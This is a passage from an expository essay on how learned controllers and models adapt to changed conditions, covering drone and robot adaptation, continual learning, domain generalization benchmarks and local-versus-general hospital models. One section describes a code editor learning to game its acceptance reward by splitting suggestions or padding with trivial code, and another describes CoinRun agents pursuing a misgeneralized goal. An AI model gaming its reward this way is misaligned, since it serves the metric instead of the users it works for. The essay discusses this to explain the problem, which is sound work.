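The first term pulls the coefficients back towards zero, which limits drift. The second reduces the error in the predicted force, φâ − y. The third responds to s, which combines the drone's errors in position and velocity. R represents the measurement noise, and P makes the drone learn faster when its coefficients are more uncertain. The controller then subtracts the predicted force from its command, so the motors counteract the wind before it pushes the drone far off course.

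O'Connell and colleagues proved that the position error shrinks exponentially until it is within a limit. This limit grows with measurement noise, errors in the learned features, the strength of the pull towards zero and how fast the coefficients change. A gusty wind therefore leaves a larger error than a steady one, even if the features are perfect.

They tested the drone in a wind tunnel on a figure-of-eight course. The table gives its average distance from the planned position, in centimetres.

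| Controller | Still air | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard nonlinear controller | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 adaptive control | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI, another fast-correcting method | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly without learned features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, features from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
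| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

The version without learned features estimates the total force of the air directly. This force changes throughout the course as the drone turns and speeds up, so the estimate is always slightly out of date. With the learned features, the coefficients need to change only when the wind does, which reduced the error in the varying wind from 12.1 to 6.9 centimetres.

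Features learned on a different drone, about half as heavy, worked nearly as well. The advantage over INDI fell from 54% in still air to 14% in the strongest wind. That wind was twice as strong as any in the training data, so the features were probably less accurate there.

The figures leave out the warm-up lap, so they cover only flight after the drone has had time to adapt. The average error was higher outdoors, at 7.5 centimetres in a breeze of up to 4.9 metres per second, because satellite positioning is less precise than the cameras in the tunnel. O'Connell and colleagues did not compare Neural-Fly with a policy trained by domain randomisation.

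Neural-Fly also has an unusually good signal to learn from. It takes 50 measurements a second of the quantity it predicts, and these measurements don't depend on its predictions. Few other systems that learn in use can compare their predictions with correct answers so quickly.

### Half a second of experience

A walking robot may fall before it has collected enough data to update a network. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by doing all the training in simulation. With its method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, the robot adapts using a short memory while the network's weights stay frozen.

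They first trained a walking policy in a simulator with varied terrain, friction, loads and motor strength. The policy received a summary of these conditions, eight numbers that a second network computed from 17 true values. A real robot has no access to the true values, so they trained another network, the adaptation module, to estimate the summary from the last half-second of movement. If a leg slips, for example, the difference between its commanded and actual movement is evidence about the ground. On the robot, the module updates its estimate 10 times a second, while the policy issues 100 commands a second.

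The module's own mistakes affect what it observes next. If it had trained only on examples of good walking, it would not have learned what to do after a bad estimate made the robot stumble. Kumar and colleagues therefore let the untrained module control the simulated robot, recorded what happened, and used the true summaries as the correct answers. They repeated this as the module improved.

In simulated tests, the success rates were:

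| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Policy given the true summary | 76.2% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation, no adaptation | 62.4% |
| System identification in use | 56.5% |
| Same policy with the adaptation module off | 52.1% |
| Repeated trials in the new conditions | 41.7% |

The fairest comparison is with domain randomisation, because a policy trained to rely on the summary will do badly without it. Rapid Motor Adaptation closed about four-fifths of the gap between the randomised policy and the one given the true summary. But the simulator changed the conditions every 100 steps on average, which suits a method that adapts in half a second and puts one that needs many trials at a severe disadvantage.

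System identification did worse because it tried to estimate the 17 physical values themselves. Several combinations of values can produce the same movement, as with the cart whose mass and motor strength could not be separated. The eight-number summary leaves out distinctions that don't affect how the robot should walk.

The group also tried giving the recent history directly to a single policy, which produced unnatural gaits and poor results in simulation. So the history may help more when a separate training task teaches the network what to extract from it. Without further training, a real robot using the group's method crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs and walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70%.

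### Before the estimate is any good

Every system that learns in use starts without local experience. Flight tests in *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) show the problem. The tests used Learn-to-Fly, a system that updates its model of the aircraft during flight. In one test, the engineers deliberately made the aircraft less stable in roll. It rolled back and forth with large errors at first, then settled as the model improved. To allow for this, the engineers had a pilot take off with the aircraft in its normal state and switch on the autopilot only after reaching the test altitude.

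Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Phys2Real*, found that a bad start could ruin a whole task. Their robot arm had to push a T-shaped block to a target position. A metal weight on the block changed its centre of mass, which changed how it turned when pushed. They trained a policy that takes the centre of mass as an input, and ten networks that estimate it from recent pushes. When the ten estimates differ, the robot treats the centre of mass as uncertain.

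To give the robot a reasonable starting point, they showed photographs of the block to GPT-5, an OpenAI model that accepts images, and asked for an estimate of the centre of mass and its uncertainty. The robot combines the two estimates by

θ = (θ_v/σ_v² + θ_r/σ_r²) / (1/σ_v² + 1/σ_r²),

where θ_v and σ_v are GPT-5's estimate and uncertainty, and θ_r and σ_r come from the robot's own experience. GPT-5 put the centre of mass 4.0 centimetres above the middle, with an uncertainty of 1.4. Suppose the robot's first pushes suggest 2.0, with an uncertainty of 2.8. The combined estimate is 3.6, mostly from the photograph. If later pushes suggest 6.0 with an uncertainty of 0.7, the combined estimate is 5.6, mostly from experience. The true value was 6.1.

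| Method | Successes, weight at top (of 21) | Successes, weight at bottom (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Given the true centre of mass | 19 | 23 |
| Photographs and experience | 12 | 24 |
| Domain randomisation | 5 | 19 |
| Experience only | 3 | 19 |
| Photographs only | 1 | 22 |

Adaptation alone was no better than domain randomisation. Wang and colleagues think this is because its estimate starts near the middle of the training range, so the first few pushes move the block into situations the policy wasn't trained on. The estimate improves too late to prevent this. The arm learns about the block only while touching it, whereas a walking robot learns about the ground with every step.

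The combined method looks clearly better than either estimate alone in the harder task, though the samples are small. A third test, in which the arm pushed a hammer, was less convincing. Both the combined method and domain randomisation succeeded in all 15 trials. The combined method took 78 seconds on average and domain randomisation took 91, but times varied so much between trials that the difference could easily be chance.

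A test that reports only final performance misses the harm a bad start can do. Wibowo and colleagues therefore propose measuring the immediate loss after a change separately from the recovery, including how long the recovery takes. A drone that loses control for ten seconds and then flies perfectly may have a good average even if it hit something during those ten seconds.

### Knowing that something changed

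The cautious approach of letting a system change only when it detects a shift is less useful than it sounds, according to *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (Zhao, 2026). Zhao trained a controller to make a simulated figure walk using only video as input, then made the figure's torso three or five times as heavy. A simple detector distinguished the changed conditions from the original one with an AUROC of at least 0.99, but it could not tell one unfamiliar change from another. Eight methods for separating new shifts from known ones had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.67.

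Correctly detecting what has changed is not enough to determine how the legs should move. Zhao's best method kept the original controller frozen and trained a small additional network for each known change, which adjusted the controller's actions when the detector found that change. This raised the score by 5 to 8 points, but the controller scored only about 26 with a heavy torso, compared with more than 930 in tests with altered friction or damping, so the figure still walked very badly after the correction.

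With weaker motors, another of the changes, the additional network seems to have lowered the score by 17 points. In training, it had learned to prefer the better of two actions 78% of the time, more often than the networks that helped. The original controller's results with weak motors ranged from almost complete failure to scores of about 90, so Zhao thinks the network learned mainly from chance differences between attempts.

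Training the original controller directly on the new conditions lowered its score in the old ones by 20 points in one set of tests and 50 in another. Zhao calls this catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities through new training, although the loss is modest for a controller that can score over 900. Applying one correction in all conditions lowered the score by 410 points. Keeping the corrections separate and switching them off in familiar conditions caused no statistically clear loss. The evidence comes from a few simulated tasks, but it suggests that a reliable alarm is only a small part of learning in use.

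### Language models: temporary and lasting changes

The simplest way for a language model to learn in use is in-context learning, where it learns from examples or instructions in its input. A shop might tell its assistant that customers in a new region have 30 days to return goods, and the assistant can apply this immediately. The change lasts only as long as the text stays in the input, so developers often add a memory, which stores notes that software retrieves in later conversations. People can read these notes and delete any that are wrong. But the software may fail to retrieve a note, and the model may ignore or misapply it.

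Test-time training changes the weights temporarily. Given a long technical manual, for example, a program can copy the model and train the copy for a few steps to predict each next word of the manual. The manual already contains the correct next words, so nobody has to label anything. The program then discards the copy after using it to answer questions about the manual. This training can help the model with unfamiliar terms and notation, but getting better at predicting the manual's next word does not guarantee better answers to questions about it.

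Some versions train a model on its own guesses, which can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose a sepsis model gives a 60% risk to patients with a certain pattern of results, but at this hospital only 40% of them have sepsis. If the program labels each patient with the model's more likely answer, it labels them all septic. Retraining on these labels pushes the model's risk estimate close to 100% without any new evidence, and its accuracy on these patients is still 40%. Designers can reduce this problem by using only confident guesses, changing few parameters and regularly returning to the original weights. None of these measures helps when the model is confidently wrong from the start, as it often is under distribution shift.

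Continual learning makes lasting changes to the weights, so that the model keeps what it learns after the conversation ends. Its main difficulty is forgetting, which can happen even when the old and new facts are perfectly compatible. Take a tiny model that predicts how many days a customer has to return goods:

days = w₁ + w₂ · (1 if the customer is in the new region, otherwise 0).

The old rule was 10 days everywhere, so w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0. The new region allows 30 days. If the developer trains only on customers from the new region, each step changes both weights by the same amount, because both contribute to the prediction. Training ends with w₁ at 20 and w₂ at 10. The model now correctly predicts 30 for the new region, but it predicts 20 instead of 10 for everyone else. Keeping w₁ at 10 and raising w₂ to 20 would have been right for both.

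Mixing old examples into the new training would lead the model to those weights. This remedy, called replay, requires keeping representative old data, which may be private or too large to store. Another remedy penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In the example, a strong penalty on changing w₁ would make training change mostly w₂. A third puts the new knowledge in a separate addition, as Zhao did and as low-rank adaptation allows. Something then has to choose the right addition for each input, and the number of additions grows with every new task.

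### When the system changes its own evidence

Products that learn from their users have plenty of data, but users' reactions are only a rough guide to whether the product helped them. Suppose a code editor earns 3 points when a programmer accepts a suggestion and loses 1 when the programmer rejects it. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1,

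which is positive when p is above 25%. Training on this reward should teach the editor to keep quiet when its suggestion is probably unwelcome.

It can also teach the editor to game the reward. If the editor splits one useful suggestion into three fragments and the programmer accepts all three, it earns 9 points instead of 3 for the same code. It might also learn to suggest mostly closing brackets, which are easy to get right but save little time. The developer could base the reward on how much accepted code remains an hour later, which removes the incentive to split suggestions. But the editor might then suggest long, harmless comments that nobody bothers to delete. Each repair requires someone to keep comparing the reward with what programmers want as the model changes.

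The problem is more serious when acting on a prediction changes the outcome. Suppose that 60 of every 100 patients with certain symptoms would develop sepsis without early treatment. The model raises an alert for all of them, doctors treat them early, and only 20 develop it. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, it learns that the symptoms carry a 20% risk. If the alert threshold is 30%, the model stops raising alerts for these patients, and 60 of every 100 develop sepsis again. The next retraining restores the alerts, and the cycle repeats. As with the delayed autopilot, each correction responds to a situation that the previous correction has already changed.

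More frequent retraining would only speed up the cycle. The hospital could keep the records from before the alerts, but those become outdated as patients and treatments change. It could record who received early treatment and estimate what would have happened without it, but this would require assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others. Withholding alerts from a random group would give the clearest answer, but few hospitals would do this once they believed the alerts saved lives. They could instead randomize something less risky, such as an extra reminder to doctors who have already received an alert, and use it as an instrument to estimate the effect of treatment.

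## Does variety in training carry over to conditions nobody sampled?

There are two possible explanations for the successes of training on many conditions. One is that a model trained on enough variety learns what all the conditions have in common, so it will also work in unsampled conditions, which the training data doesn't represent. The other is that variety only makes it more likely that the training data covers conditions similar to those the model will meet in use. If so, a model trained at fifty hospitals does well at the fifty-first because that hospital resembles some of the fifty, and it would still fail at a hospital unlike any of them.

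The two explanations predict the same result in an ordinary test, but different results when the test condition is of a kind missing from the training data. A buyer who believes the first explanation should ask how varied the training data were, while one who believes the second should ask whether the data included anything like the buyer's own hospital.

### What theory guarantees

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do in a new place. It applies to models that choose between two answers. Leaving aside sampling error, it is

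ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ,

where ε_S(h) is the error rate of model h on the training conditions S, and ε_T(h) is its error rate at the place of use T.

The distance d compares only the inputs. Any two models from the family the developer is choosing from disagree at some rate in each place, and half of d is the largest gap between those two rates that any pair can produce. Suppose two sepsis models agree on every patient under eighty and disagree on every patient eighty or older. If the older group makes up 5% of the training data and 20% of the new ward, the gap is 15 percentage points, so ½d is at least 0.15. A hospital can estimate d without any diagnoses by training a classifier to tell its own records from the training records. The estimate is larger when the classifier can separate them more easily.

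The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates in the two places that any single model in the family could reach. Suppose 30% of patients in each place have records that call for opposite answers in the two places. Any model will be wrong about each of those records in one place or the other, so λ is at least 0.3. Nobody can estimate λ without correct answers from the place of use.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. At the place of use, the error rate of h is at most that of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate of disagreement exceeds the rate in training by at most ½d. In training, their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. With a training error of 8%, ½d of 0.15 and λ of 0.10, the error at the new hospital is at most 33%, though it may be much lower.

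Adding hospitals to the training data can reduce d by bringing the mixture closer to the place of use, or increase d if the added hospitals are very different. This fits the second explanation. But the bound covers every model in the family, including the worst of those with equal training scores, so it doesn't test the first explanation, that varied training tends to pick a better one.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined whether a developer can do without any of three assumptions: the inputs are similar in the places of training and use, some model in the family has a low error in both places, and the relation between input and answer is the same in both (covariate shift). If either of the first two is missing, the other two cannot guarantee that any method will succeed without labelled examples from the place of use.

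For example, suppose all the training patients are under sixty and all the new ones are over sixty. The family contains a medical rule that holds for everybody and a second rule that agrees with it up to sixty but gives the opposite answer afterwards. Both rules fit the training cases equally well, and the older patients' records can't show which is right without diagnoses. Ben-David and colleagues also showed that reweighting the training examples can greatly improve the result in one task and badly damage it in another, even when the two tasks look identical to the developer.

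These theorems show that bad cases exist, but not that they are common. A disease whose symptoms reverse at age sixty, for example, would be rare. The theorems also stop applying once the hospital has some labelled cases of its own. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data required can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. But in some settings, most of those data can be unlabelled records from the place of use, which are often cheap to collect.

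### Tests that hide one condition

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested whether special training methods make better use of variety than simply pooling the data. Their benchmark, DomainBed, contained seven collections of images, each divided into several conditions. One, PACS, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They hid each condition in turn, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They compared pooled training with eight special methods, including group DRO and invariant risk minimisation. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and hidden condition, and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

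Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz paid particular attention to how researchers choose the settings, which many earlier papers had not explained. A developer has no data from an unsampled condition, so using the hidden condition to choose between settings is cheating. They tried two legitimate rules and, for reference, the rule that uses the hidden condition.

In DomainBed, pooled training did as well as the special methods when it was run carefully. On four of the collections, it beat the best published results by between 0.8 and 2 percentage points. Some of that lead probably came from a larger network and more altered copies of the training images, but the special methods had both in DomainBed too and did no better than pooled training.

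Later results were similar. Across five collections, *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports averages of 63.3% for pooled training, 61.6% for invariant risk minimisation, 60.9% for group DRO and 63.4% for a method that blends images from different conditions. The paper's own method beat pooled training, but the paper warns against comparing averages alone. Each collection has only four or six conditions, too few to show how a method performs in unusually bad ones, where group DRO is meant to help.

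Pooled training had not solved the problem, though. On PACS, the network classified 97.8% of photographs correctly when photographs were left out of the pooled training, but only 79.1% of sketches when sketches were left out. The network had already learned from a large collection of ordinary photographs before the experiment, so photographs were not really new to it.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets in which conditions change in ways that occur in practice. Some are highly varied, with wildlife photographs from 323 cameras and product reviews from 2,586 users. On all ten, accuracy was substantially lower under the new conditions than the old ones, and existing methods for dealing with shift did not close the gap. A model that identified land use in satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, although both regions were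 in the training data.

Koh and colleagues chose the ten datasets because performance dropped on them, so the datasets don't show how often a change of conditions lowers performance. The researchers also list datasets where a change made little difference, including one on recognising objects seen from cars in different locations.

### What CLIP had already seen

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match pictures with captions from the web. Earlier image classifiers, trained mostly on photographs, did badly on drawings and paintings, but CLIP did well. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that Fang and others (2022) traced this robustness to the distribution of the training data and found that the captions, the training objective and the number of images mattered little.

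That left open which property of the data was responsible. CLIP might have learned from varied photographs to recognise a dog in any style, or it might have trained on many drawings of dogs. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and others removed near-copies of the test images from the training data, and CLIP still did well, which seemed to favour the first possibility. But the 2024 paper found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, about 11 million, were drawings, paintings or other renditions.

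So Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and trained classifiers on most of them to separate photographs from renditions. The classifiers picked out 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions from about 200 million images. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two styles. The researchers then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images.

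| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When renditions were left out of training, accuracy on them fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. Training on more photographs did not close the gap. With training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, the photographs-only model was about 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition tests as a model trained on the same number of random web images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same result with larger sets but did not test them.

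They set the filter so that about 98% of the images it accepted as photographs were photographs. That could leave a million or so other images in the set, which might have raised the 17.8%. The filter also threw out many ambiguous images, such as photographs with drawn elements, that might have helped a model connect the two styles.

Photographic variety did carry over to other photographs. On tests with unusual photographs, the photographs-only model was as robust as one trained on the full web data. Its 17.8% accuracy on renditions was also far better than guessing among so many kinds of object, so some of what it learned helped there too. But most of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles came from training on those styles.

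### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which software generates as many levels as researchers want. The player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, reported that with enough levels and training time, agents (programs that learn from rewards) learned to play all levels nearly optimally. This looks like good evidence that agents trained on varied levels learn what the levels have in common.

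However, the coin's position was also the same in every level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in the usual way and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the enemies skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. The agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels, only slightly more often than it would have by accident.

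In the original levels, running to the end and collecting the coin always earn the same reward, so an agent could not learn the difference from another million levels of that kind. Ben-David and colleagues' bound is for classifiers, but the same reasoning applies. A policy of collecting the coin works in both sets of levels, so λ is small. The distance is large because two policies that never differ in training often differ in the test.

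Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, and the agents went for the coin far more often. If running right finds about half of the misplaced coins by accident, ignoring the coin loses only about 1% of the reward, but that was enough to change what the agents learned. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. The first explanation was right here, since the agents coped with positions that nobody had sampled, though only after training had varied the position.

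The same remedy worked less well in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. The agent learned to go to the top right corner if the cheese was always there. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Training across varied conditions can also fail when they all share a misleading cue. In DomainBed's collection of coloured digits, a model sorts handwritten digits into two classes. Colour agrees with the class in 90% of images in one training condition and 80% in the other, but disagrees with it in 90% of the test images. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports test accuracies between 20% and 28% for pooled training and 13 special methods. Guessing would get 50%, so these models must have relied on colour. The paper's own method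 reached 59.9%.

Colour indicated the wrong label in 10 to 20% of the training images, a much higher rate of exceptions than the 2% of CoinRun levels with a misplaced coin. But shape was, by design, correct only 75% of the time, so colour was still the better predictor in training. In CoinRun, the coin was always the correct goal. Occasional exceptions are therefore most useful when a model that ignores the shortcut would score better in training.

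To get useful variety, a developer has to identify things that always occur together in the training data and add cases where they don't. For a hospital model, that might mean adding data from wards where staff order tests at the same hour for everyone, so that the time of a test doesn't indicate how ill the patient is. Adding a thousand more hospitals with the usual routine would not have the same effect, because test times and illness would still be linked.

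### Robot foundation models in 2026

The same question now arises for robot foundation models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many score above 90% on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 robot policies on eight of these tasks under 42 kinds of change. Twenty-two of the changes were in place before the robot started, such as a different camera angle, and 20 happened while it was working, such as someone moving the target.

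The changes made beforehand lowered every policy's average success, by 25 to 42 percentage points, and those made during the task lowered it by 17 to 33. Some of the failures resembled those in CoinRun. When the researchers moved an object, robots reached for the place where it had usually been in training, and they made the same grasping movement even when the object had been removed. The paper cautions that these examples alone do not prove memorisation.

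Rewording the instruction did little harm to most policies, possibly because the robots were ignoring it. The researchers also saw robots make nearly the same movements when the instruction was meaningless, so the small effect of rewording is not strong evidence of a robust understanding of language.

The benchmark offers two tests of whether added variety helps. One compares two versions of a policy called OpenVLA-OFT. Both trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks, and one also trained on data from an earlier robustness benchmark with its own set of changes. For changes made before the task, the version without the extra data averaged 59.3% and the version with them averaged 59.2%. For changes made during the task, the averages were 64.3% and 63.8%. These results show no sign that the extra data helped, though different groups trained the two versions, so other differences may have hidden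 a benefit.

In the other test, the researchers fine-tuned π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, on five kinds of change. They used eight tasks with ten demonstrations each, then tested the policy on tasks that were not in the fine-tuning.

| Kind of change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a new position | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Destination in a new position | 71.0% | 73.2% |
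| Obstacle in the path | 19.8% | 96.3% |
| Camera calibration | 8.1% | 20.8% |
| State of the robot | 78.7% | 91.7% |

So a little of the right variety in training can carry over to new tasks. But the test used the same five kinds of change as the training, and obstacles account for more than two-thirds of the average gain. The robot learned to avoid obstacles in tasks where it had never met one, but it still failed four times out of five when the camera was changed.

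Combined changes did much more harm than single ones. Five policies succeeded in 70% to 99% of trials under either of two changes alone, but in only 9% to 13% under both. If the two changes had caused failures independently, most of the policies would still have succeeded in more than 60% of trials. However, all five policies, though very different, scored close to 12.5%, the score for solving one task in eight. The combination may have made the other seven tasks nearly impossible, in which case the low scores would be weak evidence about the policies.

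### How much is left unsampled

Defenders of very large general models can accept most of these results and reply that they matter little in practice, because nobody has to train CLIP without drawings. At least 7.9% of the web images were renditions, and the model trained on a random sample did slightly better on renditions than on photographs. Someone who wants a sketch identified has no reason to care whether the model generalised to sketches or trained on them. To fix the remaining failures, they would collect more data until hardly any condition is new. The robots are a weaker test of this view, because many of them had their final training on a narrow set of tabletop tasks.

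This argument is good for images and speech, where the web supplies millions of examples of most things people will ask about. It is weaker for robots, which have far less data, and for any system that faces combinations of changes. Ten properties with five possible values each make nearly ten million combinations, so a training set can include every value many times and still miss most combinations.

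Some conditions also don't exist when the developer collects the data. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes an American online retailer that wanted to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. It trained its model on customers who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012, it launched a "buy one, get two free" offer. No earlier promotion had exceeded a 20% discount. Customers who received large discounts by email had been more likely to leave before the campaign, but were less likely to leave after it. A neural network's AUROC fell from 0.729 before the campaign to 0.676 for customers who joined from October 2013 onward.

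Data on more customers from the first nine months of 2012 would not have helped, because the company had not made the offer by then. The paper recommends training for the worst case and simulating plausible changes before release. That might have limited the damage if somebody had thought to simulate a change in how customers respond to discounts.

A large and varied training set can still reduce the number of new examples needed to narrow such a gap. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to sets of photographs, models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

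## How much local data it takes to beat a general model

A site that differs from other places will do better with its own model than with a general one once it has enough local data. The amount needed depends on how many parameters have to be estimated, how noisy the site's outcomes are and how much places differ. The following invented example is simple enough to work out in full.

Suppose hospitals predict some outcome from 20 measurements, and the true relation is linear:

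y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + v.

The inputs are uncorrelated, with an average of zero and a variance of 1, and the noise v also has a variance of 1. Sixteen of the weights are the same in every hospital. Each of the other four varies between hospitals with a variance of 0.01, so a hospital's value is typically about 0.1 away from the average. Nobody can predict the noise, so the quantity to compare is the excess error, the average squared error minus 1. For a model with weights u₁ to u₂₀, it is

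(u₁ − w₁)² + (u₂ − w₂)² + … + (u₂₀ − w₂₀)².

Only the squares remain because the product of two different inputs averages zero, while the square of each input averages 1.

A general model trained on a great many hospitals learns the 16 shared weights and the averages of the other four. Its squared error on each of those four averages 0.01, so its excess error is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, however many patients the local hospital has.

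If a hospital fits all 20 weights to data from n of its own patients, the variance of each estimated weight is about 1/n. Its excess error is about 20/n, so it needs more than 500 patients to beat the general model's 0.04. If it instead sets the 16 shared weights correctly by hand and fits only the other four, its excess error is about 4/n, and it needs only 100 patients to match the general model.

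Mistakes in the fixed part can eliminate this advantage. If each of the 16 fixed weights is off by about 0.056, the squared errors add up to 0.05 and the excess error is 0.05 + 4/n. This is above the general model's 0.04 for every n, so the partly fixed model never beats it. With more than 320 patients, the partly fixed model is also worse than one with all 20 weights fitted locally.

### Blending the two estimates

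The hospital can also combine what it knows from elsewhere with what it sees at home. For each of the four weights that vary, it can use

a × (local estimate) + (1 − a) × (general average),

where a is between 0 and 1. The two errors are independent, so the expected squared error is

a²/n + (1 − a)² × 0.01.

The best choice is a = 0.01/(0.01 + 1/n), which gives more weight to the more reliable estimate. The robot arm that pushed a block used the same rule to combine GPT-5's estimate with its own data. With 100 patients, both estimates have an error of 0.01, so a is one-half and the blend's error is 0.005. Over four weights, the blend's error totals 0.02, half that of either estimate alone.

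| Method | 100 patients | 500 patients | 2,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Fit all 20 weights locally | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Fix 16 correctly, fit 4 | 0.040 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Fix 16 wrongly, fit 4 | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.052 |
| Fix 16 correctly, blend 4 | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

The blend's excess error is 0.04/(1 + n/100), so it beats the general model with any amount of local data. It helps a little with 25 patients and more with every patient after that. A hospital that doesn't know which four weights vary can still blend all 20 with a single value of a. With 100 patients, the best value of a is one-sixth and the excess error is about 0.033, which is still lower than the general model's.

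Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, analysed a similar choice for hospitals that can't share patient records but can average their fitted models. If all of them have the same number of patients, averaging is better when that number is below

(noise variance) / (variance between hospitals),

and fitting alone is better above it. In one of their examples the threshold is 10. Three hospitals with 5 patients each have an error of 2 alone and 1.3 together, but with 25 patients each they have 0.4 alone and 0.8 together. With the best possible blend, joining always beats fitting alone.

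Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* that a threshold of this kind exists for a wide class of models. Below it, one shared model is the best choice in the worst case, and above it, purely local training is. Blending may still reduce the error by a constant factor, which theorems of this type usually ignore. In the hospital example, a blend can at most halve the error of the better estimate.

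### Which assumptions matter

The ratio of noise to variation between places matters most. If the noise variance were 4 instead of 1, the two break-even points would rise from 500 and 100 to 2,000 and 400. If the four weights varied twice as widely, the general model's excess error would rise from 0.04 to 0.16, and the break-even points would fall to 125 and 25. The figure of 0.04 is an average over hospitals. An unusual hospital could have an excess error of 0.16, and it would gain from local fitting with much less data.

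The calculation also makes the generous assumption that the general model's averages are exact. If its developers had data from only four hospitals, even with unlimited patients in each, its expected excess error at a fifth hospital would be 0.05. If the fifth hospital came from a different population, the calculation would put no limit on the error.

Other assumptions matter less. Donahue and Kleinberg give the exact error of a local fit with D weights as D/(n − D − 1) when the inputs follow a normal distribution and the noise variance is 1. Using this formula moves the break-even points only to 521 and 105. Correlated inputs would leave both points unchanged, as long as the four weights vary independently. Correlation would also make a wrong fixed part less harmful, because the four fitted weights could make up for some of the mistake.

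A neural network has far too many parameters to count this way. But pretraining has much the same effect as fixing 16 of the weights, because it leaves less for the local data to determine. In practice, the amount of local data needed depends on how much pretraining leaves undetermined.

### Robots in homes they had never seen

For household robots, it may leave very little. *π0.5* (2025) reports an experiment on Physical Intelligence's robot policy that comes close to the comparison above. The researchers trained versions of the policy on recordings of wheeled, two-armed robots from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations. They gave every version the same number of distinct training samples, so more locations meant less data from each. They then tested the versions on four jobs, including making a bed and putting dishes in the sink, in mock-ups of homes that were not in the training data. Performance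 generally improved as the number of locations grew.

The researchers also trained a control version on data from the test homes, and the version trained in 104 other places did about as well. Once the policy had seen that many homes, differences between homes affected its performance too little to show in the results. But the researchers ran only 10 trials per job in related tests, so they could easily have missed a small advantage for local data.

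Both versions depended on other data, including recordings of different robots in homes and laboratories. Without it, both performed much worse, even the one trained in the test homes. Like the hospital that fits all 20 weights itself, that version had to learn from local data alone how to grasp a cup as well as what one particular kitchen looks like.

This experiment used familiar jobs and robots in new homes. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) gave π0.5 tasks that it could not do at all. They first fine-tuned it on a single demonstration. Then they froze it and trained a small additional network to correct its movements, with only the success or failure of each attempt as feedback.

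| Tasks | No local data | One demonstration | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten simulated tabletop tasks | 0% | 33.5% | 91.2% |
| Three simulated kitchen tasks | 0% | 22.2% | 89.3% |
| Two tasks on a real two-armed robot | – | 33.5% | 73.5% |

The kitchen average leaves out a fourth task, loading and closing a dishwasher, on which every method scored zero. The real robot attempted each task 15 times, so its results correspond to about 10 successes in 30 before practice and 22 in 30 after. Chance is unlikely to explain that gain, though it could explain the gain on the easier task alone, from about 6 in 15 to 10 in 15.

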